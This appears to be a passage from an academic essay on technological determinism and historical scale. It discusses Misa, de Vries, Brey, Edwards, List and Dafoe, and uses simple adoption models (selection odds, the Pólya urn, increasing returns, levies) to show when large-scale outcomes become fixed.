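Misa's later work makes the attribution hard to defend. In *Findings follow framings*, Misa (2009) says that scholars "want and need diverse methodologies" for studying technology and culture. The article's main question is how to identify the nature of technological change when research at different scales gives contradictory results. If Misa had thought the micro results were simply correct, he would have had no contradiction to resolve. He also doesn't establish that different processes operate at different scales. That could explain the contradictory findings, but so could bad assumptions on one side or both.

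### Whether the closer view is the better one

A micro historian has usually read the letters and account books, while a macro historian often relies on other people's summaries. This gives the micro historian an advantage in establishing what happened in one place, but less of one in judging how typical that place was.

The economic historian Jan de Vries (2019), in *Playing with Scales*, makes this case about historical method in general, without discussing technology. He is criticizing the hope that microhistory can restore human agency to global history. He asks whether the agency we see up close is an "illusion of small scale". People seem free at that scale partly because the structures that constrain them are barely visible. He quotes the historian Nicholas Purcell's remark that "most people, most of the time, use their agency to reproduce structures", and adds that a collection of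 microhistories showing this would be uninteresting, so historians rarely write them.

The way historians select cases can make resistance look more common than it was. Suppose workers resist a new machine in 50 of 1,000 mills, and historians write 20 detailed studies, 18 of them about resistance. Even if every study is accurate, 90% of the literature describes something that happened in 5% of the mills. The labour historians' accounts of rejected machines show that rejection was possible, which is enough to refute hard determinism, but not that it was common.

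De Vries finds the opposite fault in quantitative historians, who may dismiss an unusual case as noise when it is a sign that their theory is wrong. He met both attitudes as a student, after finding a tax record that listed several thousand land users in the Dutch province of Friesland. His economics adviser thought a random sample would do, but his history adviser asked what he might miss by not copying every entry. He copied them all and found no exceptional farmer to write about. De Vries concludes that the right scale depends on the question. Micro evidence is therefore not better as a general rule. A study of Harpers Ferry is better evidence about what happened there, but not about how interchangeable parts spread across American industry.

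An illusion is harder to rule out, since each side can accuse the other of having one. Brey's analysis helps by separating size from level of abstraction, which he argues the terms "macro" and "micro" mix up. One thing is larger than another if it can contain the other as a part, as an economy contains its firms, and more abstract if it is more general, as "vehicle" is more general than "bicycle". Larger things are often more abstract, but not always. Brey points out that "the modern self" is both smaller and more abstract than the protest marches at George W. Bush's inauguration. Similarly, British cotton spinning between 1780 and 1900 is a large but fairly concrete subject, while "mechanisation" is abstract and has no definite size.

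An outcome can seem fixed at a coarse scale for two reasons. If the description is coarser only because its terms are more general, the determinism is a product of the vocabulary. But a historian can also keep the same terms and count more mills over more years. If the outcome becomes more predictable as the count grows, that is a fact about the mills, and we need to explain it.

This suggests testing for an illusion with evidence that is both large in scale and detailed. De Vries uses the term "nanohistory" for research that assembles thousands of small recorded events, such as sales, tolls, tax payments and contracts. A yearly register of every spinning machine in a county would be similar evidence. Suppose it showed almost every mill changing over within thirty years, including those where workers had fought the change. That result could not be attributed to imputing motives or to viewing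 the mills from too far away, because the register would record what each mill did and not why.

De Vries also insists that time is a separate dimension of scale. A study can cover the whole world but only a single year, and he complains that much global history is close to this. If a union can delay a machine for ten years but not fifty, resistance will look successful in a ten-year study, however many countries it covers.

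Different processes may also operate at different scales partly because a single place doesn't contain all of them. A historian working in one mill's archive can follow the owner's decision to buy an engine. But the bankruptcies of rivals who didn't buy one happened elsewhere, and the owner may never have mentioned them. If those bankruptcies explain why the engine spread, the historian won't find the explanation in the mill's records, however carefully they read them. Dafoe's theory relies on this kind of competition, and there are also simple models in which many free choices add up to a fixed total.

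Brey gives another reason to supplement micro studies with larger ones. He argues that to explain why certain men in late nineteenth-century England were drawn to the high-wheeled Penny Farthing bicycle, a historian probably needs an account of masculine culture at the time, which a study of a few cyclists and manufacturers can't provide. Because ideas of masculinity are not a technology, the example shows that large-scale causes can matter without supporting technological determinism. Brey accepts that most macro theories of modern society have the faults Misa describes, but denies that they must have them. Large structures always constrain what individuals do, but may still leave several outcomes open.

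### Firms, professions and standards bodies

In 1988 Misa wrote that some historians and sociologists had recently taken steps towards the "difficult feat" of showing technology as both socially constructed and society-shaping. He made his own proposal in "Retrieving Sociotechnical Change from Technological Determinism", a chapter in the 1994 collection *Does Technology Drive History?* He recommended studying firms, engineering professions and the bodies that set technical standards, which operate at a level between the single workplace and the whole economy.

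Suppose that dozens of workshops make steam boilers to their own designs, and some of the boilers explode. A committee of engineers, boiler makers and insurers meets to agree on a minimum plate thickness. Its members bargain, and the makers of thin boilers may lose. Insurers then refuse to cover any boiler that falls short, so a distant mill owner has to buy the thicker kind. A historian studying the committee would find a social choice, while one studying the mill would find a technical requirement that nobody there chose. Someone who studies the standard itself can see both, and can say roughly when the thickness stopped being open to choice. Brey describes a similar process of stabilisation, in which people stop disputing what a technology is for and how it should work, though they can reopen the dispute later.

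The intermediate level also bears on Heilbroner's condition, because a standards body is an agency able to guide technology, even if it is private and its powers are narrow. A historian who looks only at parliaments and markets may therefore underestimate how much guidance there is. But a committee of manufacturers may only write down what competition would have brought about anyway. Comparing countries is one way to find out. The committees probably mattered less than the pressures they shared if they settled on nearly the same rule without contact, and mattered more if their rules differ and the differences last.

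Studying the middle, or "meso", level doesn't by itself connect it to the micro and macro levels. In a 2009 article, Misa calls for strategies for moving between the three, and Brey lists four. A scholar can break a large thing into its parts, place a small thing within a larger pattern, apply a general theory to one instance, or make a general idea concrete by studying examples. Paul Rosen combined several of these to explain why the design of mountain bikes kept changing. He drew on the geographer David Harvey's theory of a shift from standardised mass production to more flexible manufacturing. To link this theory to the bikes, he had to treat the design changes as an instance of the product variety it predicts, and to study the cycle industry and its advertising, which lie between a single bicycle and the world economy.

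De Vries doubts that historians can "zoom in and out" in this way. The metaphor implies that they see the same object at different resolutions, but microhistorians don't design their studies to add up to anything larger. He makes an exception for true case studies, where the researcher starts from a theory and chooses cases that differ in known respects. The mule-spinning research from the previous section comes close, because employers in Lancashire and New England had similar machines but different relations with their workers. Such comparisons are much more useful for testing determinism than an account of a single factory.

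### Edwards on infrastructure

Paul Edwards took the argument about scale further in *Infrastructure and Modernity* (2003), an essay in *Modernity and Technology*, which Misa edited with Brey and Andrew Feenberg. *Infrastructure and Modernity* discusses the large systems on which modern societies depend, such as communications networks, energy supply and banking. When Edwards presented the work at a seminar that August, its title referred to "scales of force, time and social organisation", so the number of people involved was only one of the scales he had in mind.

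As Brey summarises the argument, infrastructures mediate between the people whom micro studies describe. Two merchants may negotiate freely over the telephone, but the network determines whom they can reach, how quickly and at what price. The merchants will not normally mention this, and a historian who studies only them may miss it. Brey adds that relations in premodern societies usually didn't pass through infrastructures, so micro studies can describe them more fully. If this is right, the gap between micro and macro findings has changed over time. A close study of a medieval village leaves out less than an equally close study of a modern household, which omits the electricity grid, the water supply and the banks. Scale would then matter more in some societies than in others, a condition that Misa did not include in his 1988 claim.

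According to *The Anthropological Study of Infrastructure* (2016), Edwards also criticized technology studies for concentrating on new and fast-changing devices and neglecting mature systems that people now take for granted. This is another selection problem, but here the cases are selected by age rather than by conflict. New devices often come in rival designs, and their users haven't yet settled what they are for, so a field that mostly studies them will tend to find technology open to choice. Researchers who studied only old sewers and railway gauges would probably find little room for choice.

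Edwards's later chapter *Infrastructuration* (2019) added habits and routines to the parts that make up an infrastructure. Everyone who uses a system has to learn certain routines. Once these become automatic, people stop noticing the system, and their habits help keep it as it is. The title alludes to the sociologist Anthony Giddens's idea of "structuration", that individual action and social structure continually produce each other. This makes Purcell's remark about agency somewhat more concrete, because people who use a system in the ordinary way are also maintaining it.

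Infrastructure can also reverse the usual relation between scale and choice. A close study of a single driver would find no real choice about which side of the road to use. Yet Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right in September 1967, after the government had spent several years preparing drivers, vehicles and roads. The government had a choice that individual drivers lacked because it could change everybody's habit on the same day.

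## When individual choices add up to a fixed large-scale outcome

Allan Dafoe uses two analogies, traffic and the gas laws, to explain how individual choices could be open while their total is predictable. A traffic engineer can't name the drivers who will be on a bridge at half past eight next Tuesday, but can forecast the queue fairly well. Nobody can track a single molecule for long, but the pressure of a gas follows from its volume, its temperature and the number of molecules. If technology spreads in a similar way, we would expect the split that Misa found between close and distant studies, and both sides could be right.

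Suppose 10,000 commuters each toss a coin every day to decide whether to drive. On average 5,000 will drive, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50, so the number will fall between 4,900 and 5,100 on about 95% of days. The typical deviation is 1% of the average. With 100 commuters it would be 10%, and for the molecules in a litre of air it is far too small to notice.

This works only if the commuters decide roughly independently. If they all hear the same weather forecast, their choices become correlated, and a correlation of only 0.01 between any two commuters raises the standard deviation from 50 to about 500. Adding more commuters then hardly improves the prediction. Mill owners watch their rivals and buy from the same suppliers, so they probably resemble commuters who heard the same forecast more than they resemble molecules.

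The queue depends on office hours and the width of the bridge, both of which a city can change, so the forecast is conditional as well as scale-dependent. A gas at a steady temperature has no direction of change, whereas determinists claim that society moves from cottages to factories and stays there. The traffic and gas analogies show that totals can be predictable even when individuals are not, but they give no reason to think that the history of technology is an example.

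### Determinism relative to a level of description

The philosopher Christian List defines determinism exactly in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2011), and his definitions apply to any system that changes over time. A history h assigns a state h(t) to each time t, and Ω is the set of all histories that the laws of the system permit. The system is deterministic if any two histories in Ω that agree up to some time also agree at all later times. Otherwise, the histories branch. A rule σ gives a coarser level of description by mapping many detailed states to one coarse state. Applying σ at every moment turns each detailed history into a coarse one, and the same test for branching applies to the coarse histories.

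Suppose exactly one of three mills changes to steam each year, in an order that isn't fixed in advance. There are six possible detailed histories, and they branch because any of the mills could go first. If the coarse state is the number of steam-powered mills, all six become the same history (0, 1, 2, 3), and nothing branches. If the coarse state is instead whether the largest mill has changed, the histories still branch, because that mill may go first, second or third. Both descriptions leave out detail, but only the first makes the process deterministic.

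A coarser description is therefore not always more deterministic, and List was mainly interested in cases where it is less so. In his toy model, physical histories never branch, but grouping neighbouring physical states into a single "agential" state produces coarse histories that do. He concludes that a person can have several possible actions even if physics permits only one future. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, disputes this with a probabilistic model in which physical determinism does rule out the alternatives, and he says List is committed to the assumptions behind it. A historian who thinks a large-scale outcome can be fixed while its details are open doesn't need to settle this dispute, because that view combines indeterminism at a lower level with determinism at a higher one. List mentions this reverse case in a footnote, where he credits Jeremy Butterfield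 with discussing it.

The later paper *Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) points out that whether a history is deterministic depends on Ω, the set of possible histories, and so on the laws one assumes. The two limits on determinism change this set in different ways. A condition removes histories from it, such as all those in which a government bans the steam engine, while a scale merges histories that remain.

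A coarse enough σ would still make the claim trivially true. List guards against this by accepting a level of description only if the best available theories of the subject use it. For human action, he points to theories of decision. The history of technology has no theory of comparable standing, so a historian who says the outcome was fixed in outline has to justify describing it at that level as well as the claim that it was fixed.

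### Necessity as insensitivity to the starting point

Determinism in List's sense also differs slightly from what historians argue about, which is whether an outcome was inevitable. A pencil balanced on its point and a marble released inside a bowl can both move deterministically. The pencil's exact position may fully determine which way it falls, but nobody would say it was bound to fall north. The marble's resting place seems inevitable because it ends up at the bottom wherever in the bowl it is released.

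The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem bases her account of historical necessity on this difference. In *Historical contingency* (1997), she proposes that an outcome is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, and more necessary the less sensitive it is. Necessity is then a matter of degree, and it is distinct from causation, since the pencil's fall had causes too, and from purpose, since the marble tends towards the bottom without aiming for it. On this account, human action can make a difference even if the problem of free will remains unsolved. For similar reasons, Ben-Menahem distinguishes determinism from stability in *Causation in Science*, and argues that the distinction matters to the philosophy of history. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* makes the same distinction. It treats the question of whether we were bound to end up where we are as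 a question about whether most of the possible paths converge on the present, which they might do even in an indeterministic world.

Bakaiev's *The (Im)possible Ways of History* (2019) applies the definition to the Battle of Salamis, where the Greeks defeated the Persian fleet in 480 BC. If Western civilisation would have emerged even after a Greek defeat, it was to that extent necessary. Bakaiev finds it hard to imagine the same civilisation if the Persians had destroyed Athenian democracy, and he suspects that no historical outcome is completely insensitive. But he explains that an outcome can come close if several causes were each enough to produce it, because removing one then makes little difference.

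The battle's importance in this example also depends on what "Western civilisation" means. The phrase may mean anything from cities and writing in western Europe to a particular tradition of drama and philosophy, and the more it includes, the more the battle matters. Ben-Menahem discusses this dependence on description in her chapter *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009).

*How fragile was history?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a related distinction between relativity, which somebody else would have arrived at before long if Einstein had never been born, and *The Brothers Karamazov*, which nobody would have written without Dostoevsky. The claim about relativity is a conjecture, but the simultaneous inventions that Heilbroner collected give it some support, because they are evidence that a device gets invented whoever the inventors are. Whether the device then spreads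 is a separate question, and two simple models with made-up numbers can illustrate what the answer depends on.

### An illustration of selection

Let p be the share of mills that use a new engine. The odds of use are p/(1 − p), so a share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. In each round the odds multiply by 1 + s, where s measures the engine's advantage. After n rounds,

p(n) / (1 − p(n)) = (1 + s)^n × p(0) / (1 − p(0)).

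The share reaches half when the odds reach 1. With s = 0.10 and a starting share of 1%, that takes ln 99 / ln 1.10, or about 48 rounds. A starting share of 5% needs about 31. Two regions that differ only in this respect would develop as follows:

| Round | Share, starting at 1% | Share, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 6.4% | 26.1% |
| 40 | 31.4% | 70.4% |
| 60 | 75.5% | 94.1% |
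| 80 | 95.4% | 99.1% |
| 100 | 99.3% | 99.9% |

The gap between the regions grows from 4 percentage points to 39 by round 40, then shrinks to less than one point by round 100. A historian would be right to conclude that the small early difference had a large effect if they compared the regions at round 40, and almost none if they compared them at round 100. In Ben-Menahem's terms, the timing is contingent and the final outcome is close to necessary.

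The size of s matters as much as its sign. With s = 0.02, the region that starts at 1% needs about 232 rounds to reach half. If a round is a year, that is roughly as long as the history of industrial steam power, and a war, a new law or a better engine could easily intervene in that time. A technology can therefore have a real advantage that is of little use for predicting anything within a lifetime.

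The formula doesn't require owners to calculate. The odds can rise because owners compare costs and switch, or because owners who don't switch lose business to those who do. Misa's objection that macro theories attribute rationality to people applies to the first mechanism but mostly not to the second.

The formula is misleading when there are very few adopters because it treats their number as a smooth quantity. Suppose instead that each adopter leads to an average of 1.1 adopters in the next round, with the actual number following a Poisson distribution. A technology that starts with one adopter then has about an 82% chance of dying out, despite its advantage. If it starts with 20 adopters who spread it independently, that chance falls to about 2%. Repeated invention has the same effect as extra adopters, since each new inventor gives the technology another chance to spread. If a useful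 machine is invented only once and then vanishes, its disappearance therefore doesn't show that selection was absent.

The advantage can also differ between trades. Little (2010), in *History of Technology*, discusses research by Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin on alternatives to mass production. Mass production ruined textile weavers in the 1820s, and Little accepts that this was because it was more efficient. But Sabel and Zeitlin argue that skilled artisans in glass, silk, watches and metalworking could have competed with the factories, and that political and class factors decided the outcome. American factories went on making locomotives, jewellery and furniture in small batches with skilled workers until at least the 1960s. In the model's terms, s was large for cloth and perhaps close to zero for watches. If so, "mass production wins" is a reasonable claim about cloth but a poor one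 about watches at any scale.

### The Pólya urn and increasing returns

The other illustration is the Pólya urn, a standard example in probability theory. An urn contains one red and one black ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the colours stand for two technologies, each new user picks one with probability equal to its current share, and neither technology has any advantage.

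The first draw is red with probability 1/2, and if it is, the second is red with probability 2/3. The probability of two reds is therefore 1/3. Two blacks are equally likely, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). In the long run, the share of red balls in any one urn approaches a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

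Early draws affect the final share most. The first draw moves the red share from a half to either one third or two thirds. Once the urn holds 100 balls, a single draw can't move the share by as much as one percentage point. Someone who began watching at that stage would see a nearly constant share, say 71%, and might wrongly infer that a law fixed it there, when a second urn could just as well have settled at 20%. Stability over time is therefore poor evidence that an outcome is insensitive to starting conditions. Testing for that requires comparing separate runs, which are seldom available for historical events.

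Looking at a larger scale does make the outcome more predictable if there are many separate urns. The average red share over 1,000 of them will almost certainly be within a few percentage points of a half, for the same reason that the number of commuters is predictable. But a thousand towns that trade with and copy one another are closer to a single urn, so the result for all of them together is no more predictable than the result for one.

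The economist W. Brian Arthur analysed a related process in "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989). Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. With constant returns, each buyer follows that preference, and the market ends up evenly divided whatever the order of arrival. With increasing returns, each purchase makes a technology more attractive to later buyers, for instance because its makers learn from experience. If A gets far enough ahead by chance, even buyers who naturally prefer B choose A, and the market is locked in. Arthur calls a process ergodic if different sequences of small events all lead to the same result. His market is ergodic with constant returns but not with increasing returns.

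In the Pólya urn, each color's final share can take any value, whereas in Arthur's market with increasing returns, one technology takes the whole market. An observer of Arthur's market could safely predict that a single technology will dominate, but not which one, as with VHS and Betamax.

Increasing returns can also defeat a technology with a built-in advantage. Suppose the new engine's odds multiply each round by 1 + 0.10 + 0.4(p − 0.5), so that its appeal depends partly on how many mills already use it. The engine's share then grows only if it is above 25%. A region that starts at 1% or 5% eventually loses the engine, even though the engine has the same fixed advantage of 0.10 as in the table. Little cites the Dvorak keyboard as a potentially productive technology that never fully developed. The example is disputed. "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis,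 argues that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was weak. If this is right, Dvorak's failure is not evidence that increasing returns protect inferior designs.

Electric power is a better case. Little draws on Thomas Hughes's history of electrification, *Networks of Power* (1983), which describes the contest between direct and alternating current. Alternating current won, but Little sees good reason to believe direct current could have worked with suitable breakthroughs. Hughes called what happens after such a contest "technological momentum". Engineers have trained on the winning system, factories make parts for it and banks have lent money against it, so each further decision, like a late draw from the urn, is less likely to change the result.

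Hughes also compared three cities. Chicago built a few large power stations in the centre, Paris built a few large ones along the Seine outside the city, and London built many small ones across the metropolitan area. According to Little, London's fragmented supply held back its industrial development, while Chicago's industrial output grew rapidly. The statement "large cities adopted electric power" is therefore true of all three but leaves out a difference that had large-scale effects. The cities were not independent runs of history, since the same inventions and engineering knowledge were available to all of them.

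An outcome is fixed at the large scale only when some process removes the effect of early accidents. In the commuter example, that process is averaging over independent choices, and in the first model it is a constant advantage. The urn has neither, so the effects of its early accidents are permanent. A historian who claims that a large-scale outcome was fixed should be able to name the process responsible, because scale alone doesn't fix outcomes.

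### A levy that cancels the advantage

In the first model, a government can stop that process. Suppose it charges users of the new engine a levy that multiplies their growth by 1 − τ. Each round then multiplies the odds of use by (1 + s)(1 − τ). With s = 0.10, a levy of τ = 1/11, or about 9.1%, makes this product exactly 1, so a region's share stays where it started, whether that was 1% or 5%. The engine, the owners and the market are unchanged, but shares no longer tend to rise or fall. If small accidents move a share up or down, it has no tendency to return.

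With a 5% levy, the engine still spreads, but the region where it starts at 1% takes about 104 rounds to reach half instead of 48. A 15% levy makes the engine gradually disappear.

The claim "the engine takes over" holds only while (1 + s)(1 − τ) is greater than 1, and this inequality is its scope condition. The condition also gives a definite meaning to Heilbroner's description of public control as "rudimentary". In the model, control is rudimentary if τ is less than s/(1 + s), however many officials there are and however large their budget. The levy could be a tax, or a licence fee or union agreement that costs users the same amount. As with any scope condition, a historian must be able to measure s without looking at who won. Both s and τ can change, since engineers may improve the engine until the old levy no longer cancels its advantage, and the levy may weaken as adoption spreads.

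The result changes again if the levy covers only some competitors. In this example, 1% of mills have the new engine at the start, and half of those are in a country that charges the levy, but all the mills sell in the same market. The covered adopters now grow no faster than mills without the engine, while the other adopters keep their full advantage. The engine still passes half of the market, after about 55 rounds instead of 48. This takes about 72 rounds if the levy covers 90% of the early adopters, and about 96 if it covers 99%. Each tenfold reduction in the uncovered share of early adopters delays this by only about 24 rounds.

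In all these cases the covered mills end up with almost none of the market, whether they have the engine or not. The partial levy changes which owners win and when, but not which technology wins. Its supporters in the country that charges it would see their own mills decline, and could reasonably conclude that the levy had hurt those mills and only delayed the outcome.

The outcome would differ if the two groups of mills did not compete. If a closed border separated two markets of equal size, the engine would stay at 1% in the market with the levy and take over the other, so its overall share would level off at about half. A charge on imported cloth that matched the domestic levy could similarly protect the covered mills at home, but not in markets abroad.

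## Dafoe's theory that competition produces determinism

Dafoe thinks that competition often removes the effect of early accidents and pushes separate societies towards the same result. He set out this theory in a 2015 article and called it military-economic adaptationism. The historian Lynn White Jr. had argued that a new device opens a door but compels nobody to go through it. Dafoe, a political scientist who by then directed frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, replied in a February 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition "forces us through". Any group can ignore a new technology for a while, but once one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others come under pressure to adopt it, and those that refuse may lose their customers, land or independence.

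### Three conditions and what follows from them

The theory is about what one can call configurations, meaning a technology together with the organisation that uses it. A steam navy, for example, includes the ships, but also coaling stations, dockyards, trained stokers and a tax system that pays for them all. Dafoe expects competition to steer the development of such configurations if three conditions hold:

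1. Groups compete intensely and for a long time.
2. New technology makes new configurations possible.
3. Some of these configurations do better in the contest than others.

The first result is differential spread. Groups with the better configuration grow, take over their rivals or attract imitators, so a larger share of the world ends up with it. This leads to adaptation, because the configurations still in use after a long contest are mostly those suited to that contest.

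For a trend to last, competition must also keep favouring the same trait. European body armour, for example, grew heavier in the late Middle Ages, firearms later made most of it not worth its weight, and helmets and body armour came back in the twentieth century. Competition was fierce throughout, but armour showed no long-run trend. In the previous section's model, the engine that took 48 rounds to grow from 1% to half the market would fall back to 1% after another 48 if its advantage became an equal handicap.

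Dafoe sees long trends in the energy that civilisations use, the speed of transport and the durability of materials. His theory can explain these trends if more energy, speed and durability nearly always help in competition. The theory does not imply that the winning configuration is good for the people who live in it. Dafoe's example is farming, which spread widely even though the evidence suggests that the median person's health and welfare fell for a long time after people adopted it.

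### Why the pressure is hard to see up close

The words "intense and prolonged" in the first condition can be given a rough numerical meaning. Let d be the chance in any one year that a group which refuses the better configuration suffers a defeat bad enough to end its refusal. If d stays constant, the chance that the group is still holding out after T years is

(1 − d)^T ≈ e^(−dT).

With d at 1%, about 90% of such groups are still holding out after 10 years, 61% after 50 years and 13% after 200. A historian who studies one of them for a decade will usually find people keeping to their own customs and no sign of a threat, while one who covers two centuries will find that few such groups are left. Dafoe makes the same point without the arithmetic when he says that military competition is everywhere in macro history but rare in micro history, because wars are rare.

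The formula also connects the two limits on determinism. Intensity, d, is a condition in the world, while the length of the period, T, is part of the scale of study, and the result depends on their product. If d falls to 0.1%, about 82% of the groups are still holding out after 200 years, roughly the share a historian would find after only 20 years at the higher intensity. But d is unlikely to stay constant. It probably rises as the holdouts fall further behind, and it can drop if they find an ally or a better defence.

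Dafoe therefore rejects the idea that macro historians see a force only because they are too far from the evidence. He imagines scientists who study waves. Some explain waves by wind, and others by thrown stones. A colleague notices that wherever she goes, the water is highest when the Moon is overhead, but she can't say how the Moon moves water. The others could fairly ask for a mechanism, but they would be wrong to dismiss her pattern. Dafoe offers competition as the missing mechanism in the history of technology.

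### Constructivism as another kind of selection

Adaptationism is a special case of a more general theory that Dafoe calls sociotechnical selectionism, in which people keep producing new combinations of technology and organisation, and only some of these last and spread. Selectionist theories differ in what they think determines which combinations survive. In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe pictured the sources of selection as nested circles, with individual psychology and local circumstances at the centre, then culture, then military and economic competition, and finally the natural environment. For example, a new kind of workshop has to appeal to the people who build it. To spread, it also has to cover its costs, and the society that relies on it must be able to defend itself and avoid exhausting its soil or water.

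Mild constructivism fits this scheme, since its supporters study the inner circles, where users, designers and managers choose according to their own interests and ideas. In an influential 1984 article, the constructivists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described the development of the bicycle as alternating variation and selection, with social groups doing the selecting. Strong constructivism doesn't fit, because a contest can favour one gun over another only if the guns differ in ways that matter however people interpret them.

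The general theory is too broad to be informative by itself, because almost any history can be described as some things lasting and others not. Its testable claim is that the outer circles override the inner ones when competition is intense and prolonged. Dafoe leaves much of the rest of history open to constructivist explanation, but he denies that a close study of the inner circles can show that the outer ones are absent.

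### Adapting before defeat

Competition is harder for historians to find because people usually try to adapt before it destroys them. The psychologist Donald Campbell used the term "vicarious" for selection that takes place inside a model or a mind instead of in the world, and Walter Vincenti, an engineer and historian, applied the idea to aircraft. Wing designers work out what properties a wing needs, try shapes in a wind tunnel, and discard most of them there, so a bad wing can fail without killing a pilot.

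Dafoe extends this to whole societies. An army holds exercises against an imaginary enemy, and a firm copies a rival whose profits are rising. Suppose a new engine becomes available to 100 mills, 4 owners go bankrupt, and 90 others buy the engine after hearing about the bankruptcies. Someone who counted only the failures would conclude that competition determined the outcome for 4 mills, when it may have done so for 94.

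This is also why an adaptation can look like a free choice. The 90 owners may say, sincerely, that they believe in progress or take pride in a modern mill, and their children may learn the same values without ever hearing about the bankruptcies. Dafoe admits that one could equally well say that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness drives the behaviour, and calls this a methodological challenge. The two explanations have different implications if the threat goes away. If fear of rivals sustains the behaviour, it should weaken once people believe the rivals have gone, though habits may delay this by a generation, whereas little should change if the ideology doesn't depend on the threat.

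Communities also imitate each other for a reason unrelated to fitness. Dafoe notes that some communities look up to others, often powerful and wealthy ones. A country that copies a great power's artillery may be responding to a threat, but if it also copies that power's hats, it is probably copying partly for status. The spread of a practice from strong countries to weak ones is therefore only modest evidence that the practice made the strong countries strong.

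Vicarious selection is reliable only if the real contest corrects the model often enough. Engineers soon find out if their wind tunnel misleads them, because the aeroplanes fly badly, but a general staff may have to wait thirty years for a war to test its beliefs. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative, and that military historians can slip into the same assumption without stating it. If leaders overestimate what a weapon will do, competition will lead them to adopt it even though it gives them no advantage, so the outcome isn't an adaptation.

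### Who sets the rules of the contest

Dafoe ranks kinds of competition from most to least deterministic by how far nature, rather than society, sets the rules. War between strangers is the most deterministic. The two sides have no court, common customs or trusted referee, so the outcome depends heavily on what their ships and guns can physically do. A well-regulated market is the least deterministic, because the law decides what firms may sell, how they may treat their workers and what happens to firms that fail. Wars between states that observe common conventions, and trade between countries with no common regulator, presumably lie somewhere between.

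Intensity alone doesn't determine a contest's place in this ranking. Firms can compete to the point of bankruptcy under strict rules on smoke and working hours. Each firm is then under as much pressure as in an unregulated market, but the pressure pushes it towards clean chimneys and efficient use of an eight-hour day, which are aims that society chose. A parliament that dislikes the results of competition may therefore do better to change what firms compete on than to try to reduce competition.

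The ranking helps to explain Heilbroner's condition that machines make history where a society releases technical change but has only weak control over it. A market with few rules is higher in Dafoe's ranking than one with many. Dafoe also explains why people maximise, which Heilbroner took for granted. Maximising can result from selection, since owners who don't care about costs tend to lose their mills to owners who do. Because armies compete as well as firms, his theory also covers the military technology that Heilbroner set aside and periods long before capitalism.

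Heilbroner's account better explains where new machines come from. Dafoe's second condition is that technology makes new configurations possible, but competition alone doesn't guarantee this. Neighbouring peoples can fight for centuries with much the same spears, for example. Heilbroner can explain the steady supply of new machines after 1700 by markets and organised science. He also specifies what the machines require of workers, while Dafoe's theory doesn't specify this until somebody works out which configuration wins.

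They also disagree about some societies. If Heilbroner's output-driven planning ministry had no rivals at home or abroad, he would still expect determinism, but Dafoe's theory gives no reason to expect it to last, since no rival would defeat the ministry if it lost interest in output. The Soviet Union doesn't settle the disagreement, because it had both such a ministry and rivals. In 1931 Stalin said the country was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten years or go under.

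The two accounts also imply different remedies. On Heilbroner's account, a government that gained enough control over technology would end the problem within its borders. But on Dafoe's theory, the government is itself a competitor. It may have full legal power to refuse a technology and still not dare to, because a neighbour has adopted it. We then have to judge whether public control is strong enough at the level where the competition takes place, which for weapons and traded goods is often above any government.

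### Evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption

The Stalin example comes from Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* (2021), which studies whether competition between states speeds up the spread of technology. They used more than 90,000 yearly observations of twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two centuries. They measured competition by how concentrated power was in the international system. They reasoned that when a few states hold most of the power, the others have less to gain or lose by their own efforts, and when power is more evenly spread, every government has to worry about its position.

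They found that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated, and that changes in concentration came before changes in adoption. Governments' policies to promote new technology were also related to their worries about foreign rivals. This is close to vicarious selection, since most of the governments acted before anyone had defeated them. The study also usefully measures competition separately from the result that competition is supposed to explain.

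The evidence is weaker than the number of observations suggests. There is only one international system, so every country has the same value for concentration in a given year, and two centuries contain only a handful of big shifts. Anything else that changed at about the same times, such as world trade or the quality of inventions, could produce a similar pattern. Milner and Solstad also set out to explain the speed of adoption across many technologies, not why some technologies spread faster than others. Their result supports Dafoe's claim that rivalry makes governments adopt technology, but we can't tell from it whether the adopters later did better or became more alike.

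But new technology also meets resistance, according to the same study, because it threatens people who have invested in older technology, and they lobby governments to keep it out. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that such lobbies account for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. Milner and Solstad think governments usually give in to these groups when the world is calm and override them when falling behind looks dangerous.

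### Stories about fitness told after the fact

Biologists have long accused some of their colleagues of telling just-so stories, in which they notice a trait in an animal and invent an advantage it must have given the animal's ancestors. Historians can do the same. If "fit" only means "still here", then the fittest configuration survives in every possible history, and saying so doesn't explain why one configuration survived instead of another.

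The rise of the West may be an example. According to a familiar account, constant war in early modern Europe produced better guns, new tactics and stronger states, which allowed Europeans to conquer other continents. In *Myths of military revolution*, the political scientist Jason Sharman objects that European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the defining features of this military revolution. He argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies, and especially by deferring to powerful non-Western states. He has also argued that non-Western powers often made themselves easier to conquer by copying European methods, while those that fought irregular wars caused the invaders more lasting trouble.

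Sharman probably goes too far if he means that European technology and organisation made little difference anywhere, since naval strength and credit mattered a good deal in Britain's wars against Mysore in the late eighteenth century. But his criticism shows how people, knowing that Europeans were dominant by 1900, looked for something Europeans had been doing in 1600 and mistakenly assumed it was the cause. Sharman's second point is also a problem for Dafoe's theory, because it suggests that competition can reward differing from the strongest power as well as imitating it.

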